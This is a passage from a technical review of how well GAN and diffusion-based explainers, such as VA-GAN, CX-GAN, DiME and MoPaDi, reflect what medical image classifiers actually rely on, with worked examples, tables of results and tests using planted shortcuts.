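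Another approach is to divide each pixel's error by the error that is normal for that pixel. For example, an error of 0.1 would become 1 at the edge of the heart, where 0.1 is normal, but 5 in the middle of the lung, where 0.02 is normal. *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (2022) describes an autoencoder from 2020 that estimates the normal error, and reports that it greatly reduced false positives on chest X-rays.

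### Abnormal, or just bright?

Even a residual map with few false alarms may respond to brightness rather than abnormal anatomy. Behrendt and colleagues describe experiments by Meissen and colleagues, who altered the structure in scans of normal brains without changing the brightness. The autoencoders they tested could not detect the alterations, and Meissen and colleagues called such methods "white-object detection". They also marked every pixel above a brightness threshold on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which tumours look bright and the fluid around the brain looks dark. On BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans, this did about as well as the leading anomaly detectors. The structural experiment didn't involve GANs, but f-AnoGAN's residual also compares brightness pixel by pixel, so it probably has a similar weakness.

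The evidence from retinal scans fits this. Wittmann and colleagues found that anomaly detectors, including AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN, did best on fluid and deposits with sharp edges and strong contrast. They expect subtler signs, such as a retinal layer that reflects slightly less light than usual, to remain difficult to detect. They also note that f-AnoGAN was tested on small OCT scans rather than the full-width scans clinics typically use.

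A residual map can therefore be faithful to its score even if the word "anomaly" misleads readers about what the score measures. Wittmann and colleagues argue that clinicians need to know why a region was flagged. The map partly explains this by showing where the scan is brighter or darker than the reconstruction, but it doesn't show whether the cause is disease, an unfamiliar scanner or a poor reconstruction. Showing the reconstruction next to the scan would help a little, because a badly reconstructed retina is a reason to ignore the map.

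Researchers still use GANs for this task. *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection* (2024), for instance, applies one to bleeding and tumours on brain CT scans. In brain MRI, however, interest has moved to diffusion models. Behrendt and colleagues list 18 diffusion-based methods and seven GAN-based ones.

### VA-GAN and maps of class differences

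An anomaly detector learns only from healthy scans. If diseased scans are available too, a GAN can learn how the two groups differ. VA-GAN, introduced by Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, learns a function $M$ that draws a map for each diseased scan $x$. Adding the map to the scan gives

$$y = x + M(x),$$

which should look like a scan from the other group, called the baseline. The training objective is

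$$\min_M \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{baseline}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{disease}}[D(x + M(x))] + \lambda\lVert M(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $D$ is a critic, a type of discriminator that returns a score instead of a probability. It learns to give real baseline scans high scores and altered scans low ones, while $M$ learns to alter scans so that they score highly. The last term penalises large maps, because otherwise $M$ could change the scan so much that it showed a different person's brain. Baumgartner and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

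Baumgartner and colleagues avoided using a classifier because it may ignore part of a disease once it has enough evidence to decide. They showed this with 10,000 artificial images. Each "patient" image had a square in the centre and another in either the upper left or the lower right, while the "healthy" images contained only noise. The central square was enough to tell the groups apart. Gradient-based saliency maps of a classifier highlighted only that square, but VA-GAN's maps showed both squares. The researchers used correlation to measure how well each map matched the true pattern, with 1 being a perfect match. VA-GAN scored 0.94, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.36.

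VA-GAN's map is the best of these for a doctor who wants to see all the signs of a disease, but the ranking may be reversed for a developer who wants to know what the classifier uses. If the classifier ignores the outer square, a map that leaves the square out is faithful, and VA-GAN's map, which shows the square, would mislead the developer.

Baumgartner and colleagues then trained VA-GAN on 5,778 MRI scans from 1,288 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline that sometimes comes before Alzheimer's. The baseline was mild impairment, so the altered scans show an earlier stage of decline rather than a healthy brain. They chose this baseline because some people had been scanned at both stages, a rare chance to check the maps against real changes. For 50 of these people, they subtracted one scan from the other and compared the result with VA-GAN's map.

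| Method | Correlation with the real change |
|---|---|
| VA-GAN | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 |
| Map optimised to lower a classifier's prediction | 0.11 |
| CAM | 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 |

VA-GAN's maps showed shrinkage in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and around the ventricles. Both are known effects of Alzheimer's. A correlation of 0.27 is low, but Baumgartner and colleagues warn that the real difference maps are noisy, partly because two scans never line up perfectly. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a map that showed twice the true shrinkage would get the same score.

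People also get older between scans, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that VA-GAN captures effects of ageing. More generally, the map will tend to include anything that distinguishes the two groups. About half of the scans came from 1.5-tesla magnets and the rest from 3-tesla magnets. If people with Alzheimer's had been scanned more often on one type, the critic would have rewarded $M$ for making their scans look as if they came from the other.

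### Why a disease map doesn't explain a classifier

Like a plain CycleGAN, VA-GAN learns without a classifier, so its map would be the same whatever signs a hospital's Alzheimer's classifier relied on. The map needs to be faithful to the change the disease has made in this patient, which is why the repeat scans were such a useful test.

Reviews don't always distinguish between the two. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual explanation as an image that switches the classifier's prediction, but includes VA-GAN as an example. VA-GAN's images may well switch a prediction, but CycleGAN's low validity shows that we can't assume so. A developer could check by running the classifier on $x + M(x)$, and then on versions with only part of the map added. If adding the hippocampal part alone changes the decision,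 the classifier probably relies on that area.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, by Shakeeb Murtaza, introduces CX-GAN to try to improve on VA-GAN, whose critic accepts any convincing baseline image, even one with changes unrelated to the disease. CX-GAN adds CycleGAN's requirement that the original image can be recovered. One generator draws a healthy version of the scan, and another draws a map that turns this version back into the diseased one. Murtaza compared the maps with the true outlines on artificial images, chest X-rays with tuberculosis and BraTS scans. The Dice score below measures their overlap, where 100 is a perfect match.

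| | Artificial images | Tuberculosis | BraTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 18.8 | 28.6 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.0 | 45.2 | 60.3 |
| VA-GAN | 92.8 | 53.9 | 93.2 |
| CX-GAN | 95.5 | 81.5 | 94.0 |

CX-GAN has a large advantage over VA-GAN only on tuberculosis, and VA-GAN's reported Dice score there, 53.9, is doubtful. Murtaza also reports the overlap divided by the combined area of the map and the outline, which was 29.15% for VA-GAN. If $J$ is this share for a single image, the image's Dice score is $2J/(1+J)$. The mean Dice score over many images cannot exceed the value this formula gives for the mean share, so VA-GAN's score should be at most 45.1. It is also unclear how the maps were turned into outlines, because the cut-off is described as the map's highest value, which would leave only the brightest pixel.

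The 2026 paper isn't new evidence either, because Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) had already reported the same scores for CX-GAN in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their BraTS set contained 2,711 slices with tumours and 463 without, and they describe splitting the data into training and test sets by image rather than by patient. If slices from the same brain ended up in both sets, the scores will be too high.

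Zia and colleagues also compared BraTS scans with their healthy versions after blanking out the tumour in both. The structural similarity was only 0.75 out of 1, so CX-GAN had altered a good deal of tissue outside the tumour. This is a problem for a method meant to change only the disease, although some of the changes could be correct, because a large tumour pushes on the tissue around it.

Zia and colleagues say they don't aim to show which regions contribute most to a classifier's prediction, but Murtaza presents essentially the same method as a way to explain model decisions. The 2023 description is more accurate, and Grad-CAM's lower Dice scores don't make it a worse explanation of a classifier.

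Another limit of these methods is that they need a label for every scan. Behrendt and colleagues describe a GAN by Siddiquee and colleagues (2024) that learns additive maps from healthy scans mixed with unlabelled diseased ones. It outperformed existing methods at detecting patients with Alzheimer's disease or headaches, but its maps were not precise enough to outline the affected areas.

### Forecasts of a later scan

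Follow-up visits provide pairs of scans from the same patient, so a GAN can learn directly to predict the later scan from the first. The generator takes the first scan $x_0$, the time $t$ until the next one and random numbers $z$, and produces the forecast $G(x_0, t, z)$. Training against the discriminator makes the forecasts look more like real scans, and another loss term usually penalises differences from the patient's actual later scan.

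VA-GAN's brain experiment is close to a forecast in reverse, since it starts with the later scan and generates an earlier stage. Its correlation of 0.27 suggests that even the pattern of change in one person is hard to predict, at least with a method that never trained on paired scans. Comparing whole images can hide this difficulty. If a disease changes 2% of the pixels by 0.3 each, using a copy of the first scan as the forecast gives an average error of only 0.006. A forecasting GAN should therefore have to predict the later scan better than that copy does, and the comparison should focus on the parts that changed.

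A GAN can also help predict disease without generating the future scan. *Deep learning for predicting future lesion emergence in high-risk breast MRI screening*, a feasibility study, subtracts each woman's MRI scan from the one taken at her next visit. The researchers trained f-AnoGAN on small patches of these difference images, using only women who did not go on to develop breast cancer. The GAN learned how breast tissue normally changes over time, and a change that it reconstructs poorly counts as a possible precursor of a lesion. The residual again shows what contributed to the score, but only later scans can show whether the warning was right. An unusual change might also have a harmless cause, such as a difference in how the woman was positioned.

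### Uncertainty in a forecast

Suppose 100 patients have almost identical first scans, and 60 of them will develop a bright lesion within two years. A network trained only to minimise the squared pixel error would draw the average outcome, a lesion at 60% of its full brightness. The faintness gives some indication of the uncertainty, but a discriminator would learn to reject the image as unrealistic, because real patients have either a full lesion or none. Training would then push the generator to draw one or the other. If it always draws the lesion, the forecast will be wrong for 40 patients, and their images will look just as sharp as the correct ones.

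Generating many forecasts for the same patient with different values of $z$ can show how uncertain the prediction is. If 60 out of 100 forecasts contain the lesion, a map of how often it appears at each pixel would give the doctor much more information than a single image. The percentages need to be checked against outcomes. Among patients given a 60% chance, about 60% should later develop the lesion. Mode collapse can make the percentages misleading, because a generator whose output doesn't depend on $z$ will produce the same forecast 100 times, which makes the prediction look certain.

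Varying $z$ also doesn't show uncertainty caused by too little training data. To estimate that, researchers can run the network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off, a technique called dropout. According to Wittmann and colleagues, Seeböck and colleagues did this with a network trained on healthy retinal anatomy and treated areas where its output was uncertain as possible disease. Dropout could also mark the parts of a forecast that have little support in the generator's training data.

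None of this shows what the forecast is based on. A generator might predict that a brain will shrink because the hippocampus is already small, or because it has learned to associate scans from a particular hospital with rapid decline. Either could produce the same picture. Faithfulness has its usual meaning again here, because we can test what the generator's predictions are based on.

One way to test them is to reduce the forecast to a number and see which parts of the first scan affect it. Let $v$ be the predicted growth of the ventricles, measured on the forecast. Replacing a region $r$ of the first scan with typical tissue gives an altered scan $x_0^{(r)}$, and the effect of the region is

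$$\Delta_r = v\bigl(G(x_0, t, z)\bigr) - v\bigl(G(x_0^{(r)}, t, z)\bigr)$$

with $z$ kept the same, so that chance differences between forecasts don't affect the result. If the predicted growth falls from 6 to 2 millilitres when the hippocampus is replaced, but stays at 6 when a patch of background is replaced, the forecast depends on the hippocampus. The replacement has to look natural, for the same reason that black patches distort deletion tests. Saliency maps and counterfactual images could be applied to $v$ in the same way as to a classifier's score, and they would need the same tests of faithfulness.

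## Can an image that changes the decision still misrepresent the classifier?

It can, and a model with only two features is enough to show how. Let $a$ be the width of a patient's heart and $b$ the amount of fluid in the lungs, both on a scale where the average patient scores 0 and the variance is 1. Heart failure often causes both, so suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8. The classifier's probability of disease is

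$$C(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4a}},$$

which depends on the heart and ignores the fluid.

Suppose a patient has a narrow heart, $a = -1$, and the average $b$ for that width, $0.8 \times (-1) = -0.8$. The classifier returns 0.018. To change the decision, a GAN widens the heart to $a = 1$, and the classifier returns 0.982. But patients with hearts that wide have an average $b$ of 0.8, so a GAN that has learned what real X-rays look like will tend to add fluid as well, raising $b$ by 1.6. The new image is realistic and changes the decision, although the added fluid has no effect on the classifier.

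The discriminator pushes the generator to add fluid. Among patients with $a = 1$, $b$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Leaving $b$ at −0.8 would put it 2.7 standard deviations below their average, and such X-rays are about 35 times rarer than those with $b = 0.8$. The reconstruction loss discourages adding fluid because it penalises every change to the patient, so the final value of $b$ depends on the weights of the two terms.

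The same pair of images would also be valid for classifiers that work quite differently. Each score in the table goes through the same function as $4a$ did above.

| Classifier's score | Original image | Redrawn image | Redrawn, fluid restored | Redrawn, heart restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4a$ (heart only) | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| $5b$ (fluid only) | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
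| $2a + 2.5b$ (both) | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three classifiers agree on the probabilities for both the original and the redrawn image, so checking validity can't distinguish them, but restoring one feature at a time to its original value can.

### A red dot on every melanoma

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues created this situation with real images. They trained a classifier to tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes in magnified photographs of skin. None of these photographs had a red dot in the corner, so the classifier is unlikely to depend on one. They then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data, but not to the images used to train the classifier.

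DeGrave and colleagues first used the same kind of discriminator as Singla and colleagues, which receives each image together with its bin of classifier probabilities. The generator altered the dot, and a reader could easily have concluded that the classifier uses red dots. They then removed the bin from the discriminator's input, so that it assessed only whether an image looked real, and the generator did not change the dot.

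The two-feature example suggests why this helped. A discriminator that is given an X-ray's intended bin can reject a top-bin image for its dry lungs alone, because dry lungs are rare in that bin. Without the bin, dry lungs are not unusual, so the discriminator has to detect that they rarely occur with a wide heart. That is harder to learn, but a strong discriminator could learn it, so the new design probably weakens the pressure on the generator to change the lungs without removing it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute their version changes matters to the classifier, but one planted dot, shown in example images, is thin support for such a general claim.

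The problem grows with the correlation. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy and Balasubramanian (2022) measured confounding by the correlation between attributes and found that counterfactual images become harder to generate as confounding increases. In the two-feature example, the unneeded change in $b$ is twice the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 would have changed $b$ by 0.6.

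### Tumours added and erased

A GAN can also invent or remove a lesion to match its training data. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to turn one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). Both types show the same brain, so a correct translation keeps any tumour and adds none.

They started with 1,700 slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours, and held out 300 for testing. They then varied the share of T1 training images that contained a tumour, using 11 values from 0% to 100%. For each value they trained a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN that learned from matched pairs, and a network that only minimised pixel error, which made 33 models. They used a separate classifier to detect whether each translated image contained a tumour.

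CycleGAN did worst. It erased tumours when its T1 training images were all healthy, and drew tumours in healthy brains when they all had tumours. With mixed training data, the share of translated images that a classifier judged to have a tumour rose with the share of tumours in the training data. The conditional GAN was steadier, but its pixel error still varied with the mix, and the tumours in some examples grew as tumours became more common in training. The network without a discriminator was the least biased, and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the individual percentages are rough, but its mistakes are unlikely to have produced a trend that followed the training data. Cohen and colleagues advised against giving such images to doctors for direct interpretation.

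These networks didn't explain a classifier, but the training of a GAN explainer can reward the same kind of error. If most of the X-rays that a classifier confidently labels as effusions show a chest drain, training can reward the generator for drawing drains in patients who never had one.

The cycle loss is a weak safeguard, because the second generator can remove the drain again. It also doesn't guarantee that an erased feature is gone. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, describes how CycleGAN learned to hide features of the source image in its output. A tumour could disappear from view but leave a faint trace that the second generator uses to redraw it. The review suggests an extra reconstruction loss in areas where someone has marked a feature. That would help with known lesions and devices, but not with features nobody has marked.

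### Lost details and repeated images

Some changes are copying errors, as when Singla and colleagues' explainer lost pacemakers. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing two redrawn images of each lesion, one that the classifier rated benign and one it rated malignant. But a detail that is copied into only one of the two still looks like a reason for the decision.

In the extreme case, the generator produces almost the same image for different patients. A 2026 comparison of explainers found this with a GAN. If a generator returned the same convincing diseased X-ray for every healthy patient, its validity would be 100%, but a difference map would mostly show how each patient's ribs and heart differ from those in that X-ray. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* attributes false positives in VA-GAN's maps to a milder mismatch of this kind between the scan and its counterfactual.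 An easy check is to compare the outputs for different patients, which should differ about as much as the original scans do.

### Changes too small to see

A change to the image that no reader would notice can also change a classifier's decision. For example, a classifier might add up the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 1% of the brightness range, and lowering the others by the same amount, raises the score by $65{,}536 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 6.6$. That is enough to take the probability from 0.04 to 0.96. A change like this is called an adversarial perturbation.

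Training a GAN explainer with the classifier's gradient can teach the generator to add a faint pattern that changes the classifier's decision. The generator could also draw a convincing effusion, which satisfies the discriminator, and the reader would see only the effusion. Singla and colleagues' test without the adversarial loss showed that an image can change the decision without realistic anatomy.

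Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested how often this happens. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and ran it on the same counterfactual images. A change that works only because of the original classifier's exact weights should fail on the copy. The results below are for Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. All four explainers use diffusion models, and Bender and colleagues developed SCE.

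| Explainer | Changed the classifier's decision | Share of these that also changed the copy's | Changed both, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% |

DiME has by far the highest validity and SCE the lowest, but SCE scores higher than DiME when an image must also change the decision of a near-identical copy of the classifier. A developer choosing by validity alone would have picked DiME, even though most of its images failed on the copy.

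The copy is an imperfect test, because a change that affects only the original classifier still shows how that classifier behaves. Someone worried about tampering, for instance, may want to know about an adversarial pattern. The explanation becomes misleading when the reader attributes the faint pattern's effect to the visible effusion.

### Features the generator cannot draw

An image can also mislead by leaving out a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose there is a third feature $c$, such as fine hair on the skin around a lesion, and the classifier's score is $4a + 4c$. A generator that cannot draw hair never changes $c$, but it can still change the decision by changing $a$ alone. Validity is therefore high, and the image looks like a complete explanation even though it omits $c$, which matters just as much as $a$.

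DeGrave and colleagues found that the original generator design for progressive exaggeration failed to reproduce hair, while their updated design succeeded. With the updated design, they found that several skin-cancer classifiers responded to hair, which an audit with the original generator would probably have missed. They also warn that their method gives little information about features that rarely appear in the images, such as patches stuck to the skin.

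A strong feature can similarly hide a weaker one. If the generator can change the decision by altering the lesion, it may leave the background unchanged even if the classifier also uses it. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) therefore blocks the most influential latent factors so that the explainer has to change the decision through others, and reports that this helps to uncover spurious correlations.

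Restoring changes one by one cannot catch an omission, because there is no change to restore. A more useful check is to have the generator reproduce the original image without changes and run the classifier on the copy. If the probability moves from 0.9 to 0.6, the copy has lost something that the classifier uses. StylEx includes this comparison in its training loss. The check can still miss two omissions whose effects cancel out, or a feature that is absent from the scans tested.

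### Restoring one change at a time

With real images, a developer can copy one changed region back from the original, run the classifier, and repeat this for each region. The developer can also start from the original and add one change at a time. The two procedures can give different answers, so both are worth doing.

Suppose a classifier reports effusion if it detects either the fluid or a drain, and a patient has both. The counterfactual image removes both, and the classifier changes its decision. Restoring either one alone brings the positive decision back, so each appears to be sufficient. But removing only one of them from the original image doesn't change the decision, so a developer who tried only single removals would conclude that neither matters.

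This test can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a haze over the heart and a wider heart, and a pasted region can leave a visible seam that affects the classifier. Changing a single attribute directly is cleaner, where software can do it. DeGrave and colleagues did this with colour. Their counterfactual images suggested that a pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to rate a lesion benign and another, Scanoma, more likely to rate it malignant. They shifted the colour of 20,260 real images without using a GAN, and both classifiers' outputs moved in the predicted direction. The largest average effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is good evidence about tint, but DeGrave and colleagues note that existing techniques can't reliably change most of the other attributes they found, such as irregular networks of pigment, without changing something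 else.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also test an explainer on a classifier whose correct explanation they partly know. They add a feature to the training images of one class, train the classifier, and check whether the explainer finds the feature. A convincing test needs a second classifier that doesn't use the feature. An explainer that always changes the planted feature, the mistake that the red dot exposed, would pass with the first classifier but fail with the second.

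In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) compared two such classifiers, using a CycleGAN explainer with an added term for the classifier. They drew a black dot with a 9-pixel radius in the centre of 5,413 of the 6,939 X-rays with pneumonia and 883 of the 8,851 healthy ones. In a second dataset they used a real shortcut, selecting X-rays so that 91% of the patients with effusion had a medical device but only 9% of the healthy ones did. They trained a standard classifier and a debiased one on each dataset. Debiasing gives extra weight to whichever group the classifier performs worst on, such as patients with pneumonia and no dot, so relying on the dot no longer helps the classifier.

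A separate detector estimated the probability that the dot or device was present, before and after redrawing. The last row of the table gives the average change in that probability.

| | Dot, standard | Dot, debiased | Devices, standard | Devices, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (SSIM, %) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Change in the classifier's probability | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
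| Change in the detector's probability | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The usual measures, in the first two rows, hardly differ between the classifiers, but the detector shows a large difference. Both explainers trained on the same X-rays, with the same link between dot and disease, so the difference most likely comes from the classifiers. This is some of the best evidence that a GAN explainer can reflect the classifier and not just the data. This explainer may have been able to leave the dot unchanged because the link was imperfect: 22% of the pneumonia X-rays lacked a dot, whereas every melanoma in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment had one.

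The remaining changes of 0.12 and 0.22 are harder to interpret. The debiased classifiers did better on the patients who broke the pattern, so they relied less on the shortcut, but they may still have used it a little. Alternatively, the generator may have altered dots and devices even though they did not affect the predictions. Painting the dot out of real X-rays and running both classifiers again would measure its effect directly, for comparison.

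Xing and colleagues built a shortcut into their data at ten strengths by varying how closely effusion was linked to the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, which changes the look of the whole image. At the weakest setting, effusion was present in 18% of back-to-front X-rays and 10% of front-to-back ones. At the strongest, the figures were 81% and 0.6%. The researchers trained classifiers at each strength, used their generator to redraw every test image as if the beam had come from the other direction, and counted how often the prediction of effusion changed. This rate rose from 11% to 47% as the shortcut got stronger. The area under the curve on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, because the test images contained the same shortcut and relying on it did little harm to the classifiers' performance.

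Their generator is a flow model, a relative of diffusion models. It changes a feature that the user names and is not designed to change the classifier's decision. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can use redrawn images to measure how much a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, but it does not show that an explainer would reveal the shortcut if the user had not named it.

Changing the view may also have altered the effusion itself. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check whether other attributes stayed the same. Their predictions matched the original effusion label for 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been reasonable. This could account for part of the 11%, but it can hardly explain the rise to 47%, since the same generator redrew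 the images for every classifier.

Bender and colleagues also planted a shortcut in their Camelyon17 test by taking all the malignant samples from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They scored how often each explainer changed the dominant feature, relative to how often that feature dominated the decision. FastDiME and SCE scored about 65% and ACE 13%. DiME scored only 2%, although it had changed 93% of decisions. They then simulated a user who knew the right answers and used the images to retrain the classifier. With SCE's images, errors on data without the shortcut fell by 22%, but with DiME's they rose by about 4%.

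Planted shortcuts tend to be easy to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how networks prefer simple cues, such as colour casts and watermarks, when several cues are available. A black dot is about as simple as a cue can be, and any generator can draw one. Revealing the dot is therefore weak evidence that an explainer would also reveal a faint texture left by one hospital's scanner. A better test would plant a shortcut as small and subtle as the ones the developer is worried about.

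### Changing the classifier or the generator

Another test is to change the classifier and see whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps by scrambling the classifier's weights. The test takes more work with a GAN explainer, because the developer has to retrain the explainer for the scrambled classifier. DeGrave and colleagues needed between a week and a month on one graphics processor to train each of their explainers.

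If an explainer retrained on a scrambled classifier still adds fluid to the lungs in its images, it probably learned to do so from the X-rays rather than from the classifier. If its images do change, that is only weak evidence that they are faithful, as it is for saliency maps.

Training several generators for one classifier tests whether the attributes they alter are due to chance in training. DeGrave and colleagues retrained theirs and found that the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant images, so chance was not responsible. But generators with the same design and data share the same biases, and every one of them might have altered the red dot. The developer can learn more by changing the training data. If $a$ and $b$ had a correlation of only 0.2 at another hospital, a generator trained there would move $b$ by 0.4 instead of 1.6, but it would still have to move $a$ by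 2 to produce the same change in the classifier's output. An attribute that changes by the same amount when the correlations differ is more likely to be one the classifier uses.

Testing with an independent generator also prevents a circular result. Xing and colleagues used redrawn X-rays to train classifiers to rely less on the view, then tested them with a separately trained generator. If they had used one generator for both steps, a classifier could have seemed robust only because it had learned to handle that generator's edits. In the test, the prediction changed for 11.5% of images after this training, compared with 59% for a classifier that had not received it, under the same strong bias.

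### The case for realistic images

The pressure for realism causes many of these errors, and one response is to drop it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that an audit doesn't need clinically plausible images, and that the most informative image is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class. On this view, an auditor should want to see a tiny, meaningless change that makes the classifier report a tumour.

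Singla and colleagues argue that the images should be realistic because masking or blurring a scan can create implausible anatomy, as black patches do in deletion tests. Bender and colleagues' results support this argument. On artificial images of a square against a background, SCE changed every decision, and 96.1% of the changes also worked on the copy of the classifier. Without the generative model that keeps images realistic, SCE changed only 48.5% of decisions, and 41.4% of those changes worked on the copy.

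The same concern applies to restoration tests. Only about 4 in 1,000 patients with $a = 1$ have a $b$ as low as −0.8, so restoring the fluid alone produces a kind of X-ray that is rare in the classifier's training data. The formula $4a$ works equally well on such images, but a real network might behave erratically. An unexpected result from a restored image could reflect this erratic behavior rather than how the classifier behaves on typical patients.

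In the two-feature example, the realistic image also accurately shows that patients whom the classifier rates as diseased tend to have more fluid. But suppose another hospital changes this correlation by giving patients a drug that clears the fluid before their X-ray. The classifier that uses only the heart would work as before, while the one that uses only the fluid would miss most of the disease. The explanation would have shown the same pair of images for both, so the developer would need the restoration test to know which classifier was safe to use there.

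## Do diffusion models, or methods with no image generator, explain classifiers better?

Most new counterfactual explainers use diffusion models instead of GANs. Diffusion models are easier to train and produce finer detail, but a better image isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation. For example, the diffusion explainer DiME changed 93% of decisions in Bender and colleagues' test but mostly failed on a copy of the classifier. Some researchers have stopped using image generators because any second model can add its own errors.

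### Steering the removal of noise

A diffusion model learns from real images that researchers have mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $z_t$ goes from the clean image $x$ to pure noise. A network learns to reverse this process one step at a time. It can start from pure noise to produce a new image, or from a scan with only some noise added to produce a variation on that scan.

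Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, used this to build DiME, the first diffusion explainer. They add noise to an image up to step 60 of 200 and then remove it again, pushing the image towards the target class at every step:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the network's estimates of the mean and variance of the slightly cleaner image. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the target class a low probability or when the image differs from the original. Steering the denoising with a classifier in this way is called classifier guidance. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, DiME gives the classifier's part of the loss more weight and tries again.

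An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its output for a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore completes the denoising at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. Starting from step 60, this takes $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps per attempt, whereas a trained GAN needs a single pass. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), saves time by estimating the clean image in one step. In *MaskDiME* (2026), Guo, Christensen and colleagues also restrict the changes to the pixels that affect the classifier most, and report that their method runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME. They tested it on faces, street scenes and pairs of similar-looking animals, but not on medical images.

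Jeanneret and colleagues report a better FID for DiME (3.2) than for progressive exaggeration (35.8) when changing smiles in photographs of faces. DiME's diffusion model also trains without the classifier, so a developer can keep it when updating the classifier.

The diffusion model still has a prior, which is what it has learned about how scans usually look. In the earlier example of the wide heart and the fluid, a diffusion model trained on the same patients would also learn that the two usually occur together. If only a little noise is added, the dry lungs remain visible and the model will probably keep them. If the noise hides the lungs, the model has to fill them in, and it will tend to draw fluid whether or not the classifier uses fluid in its prediction.

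### MoPaDi and the diffusion autoencoder

Another approach edits a compressed description of the image. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, built MoPaDi for microscope images of tumours. Its encoder turns a small tile of the slide into a list $z$ of 512 numbers. A diffusion model $D$ redraws the tile from $z$ and a noise image $x_T$, which holds detail that $z$ leaves out. To make a counterfactual image, MoPaDi shifts the list and redraws the tile:

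$$\hat{z} = z + \alpha k d, \qquad \hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z})$$

Moving along the direction $d$ raises the classifier's score for the target class, $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift, and $k$ is a constant. Schutte and colleagues edited knee X-rays in much the same way with StyleGAN2, but MoPaDi also reuses $x_T$, which helps preserve the original tile.

Pathology labels often apply to a patient rather than to a tile, so the classifier combines evidence from many tiles. MoPaDi redraws the five that contributed most. For classifiers of liver, lung and breast cancer types, between 97% and 100% of the redrawn tiles changed class at the largest shifts reported. These figures are weak evidence of faithfulness, because Žigutytė and colleagues chose the range of shifts by increasing them until most tiles changed class.

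Their test of staining is more informative. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. The classifier in this test predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in colorectal cancer. For each pair of images, the researchers made one hybrid, $x_s$, with the original tissue in the counterfactual's colours, and another, $x_m$, with the counterfactual's tissue in the original colours. If $f$ is the classifier's score, the effect of the stain is

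$$\phi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_s) - f(x) + f(\hat{x}) - f(x_m)\bigr]$$

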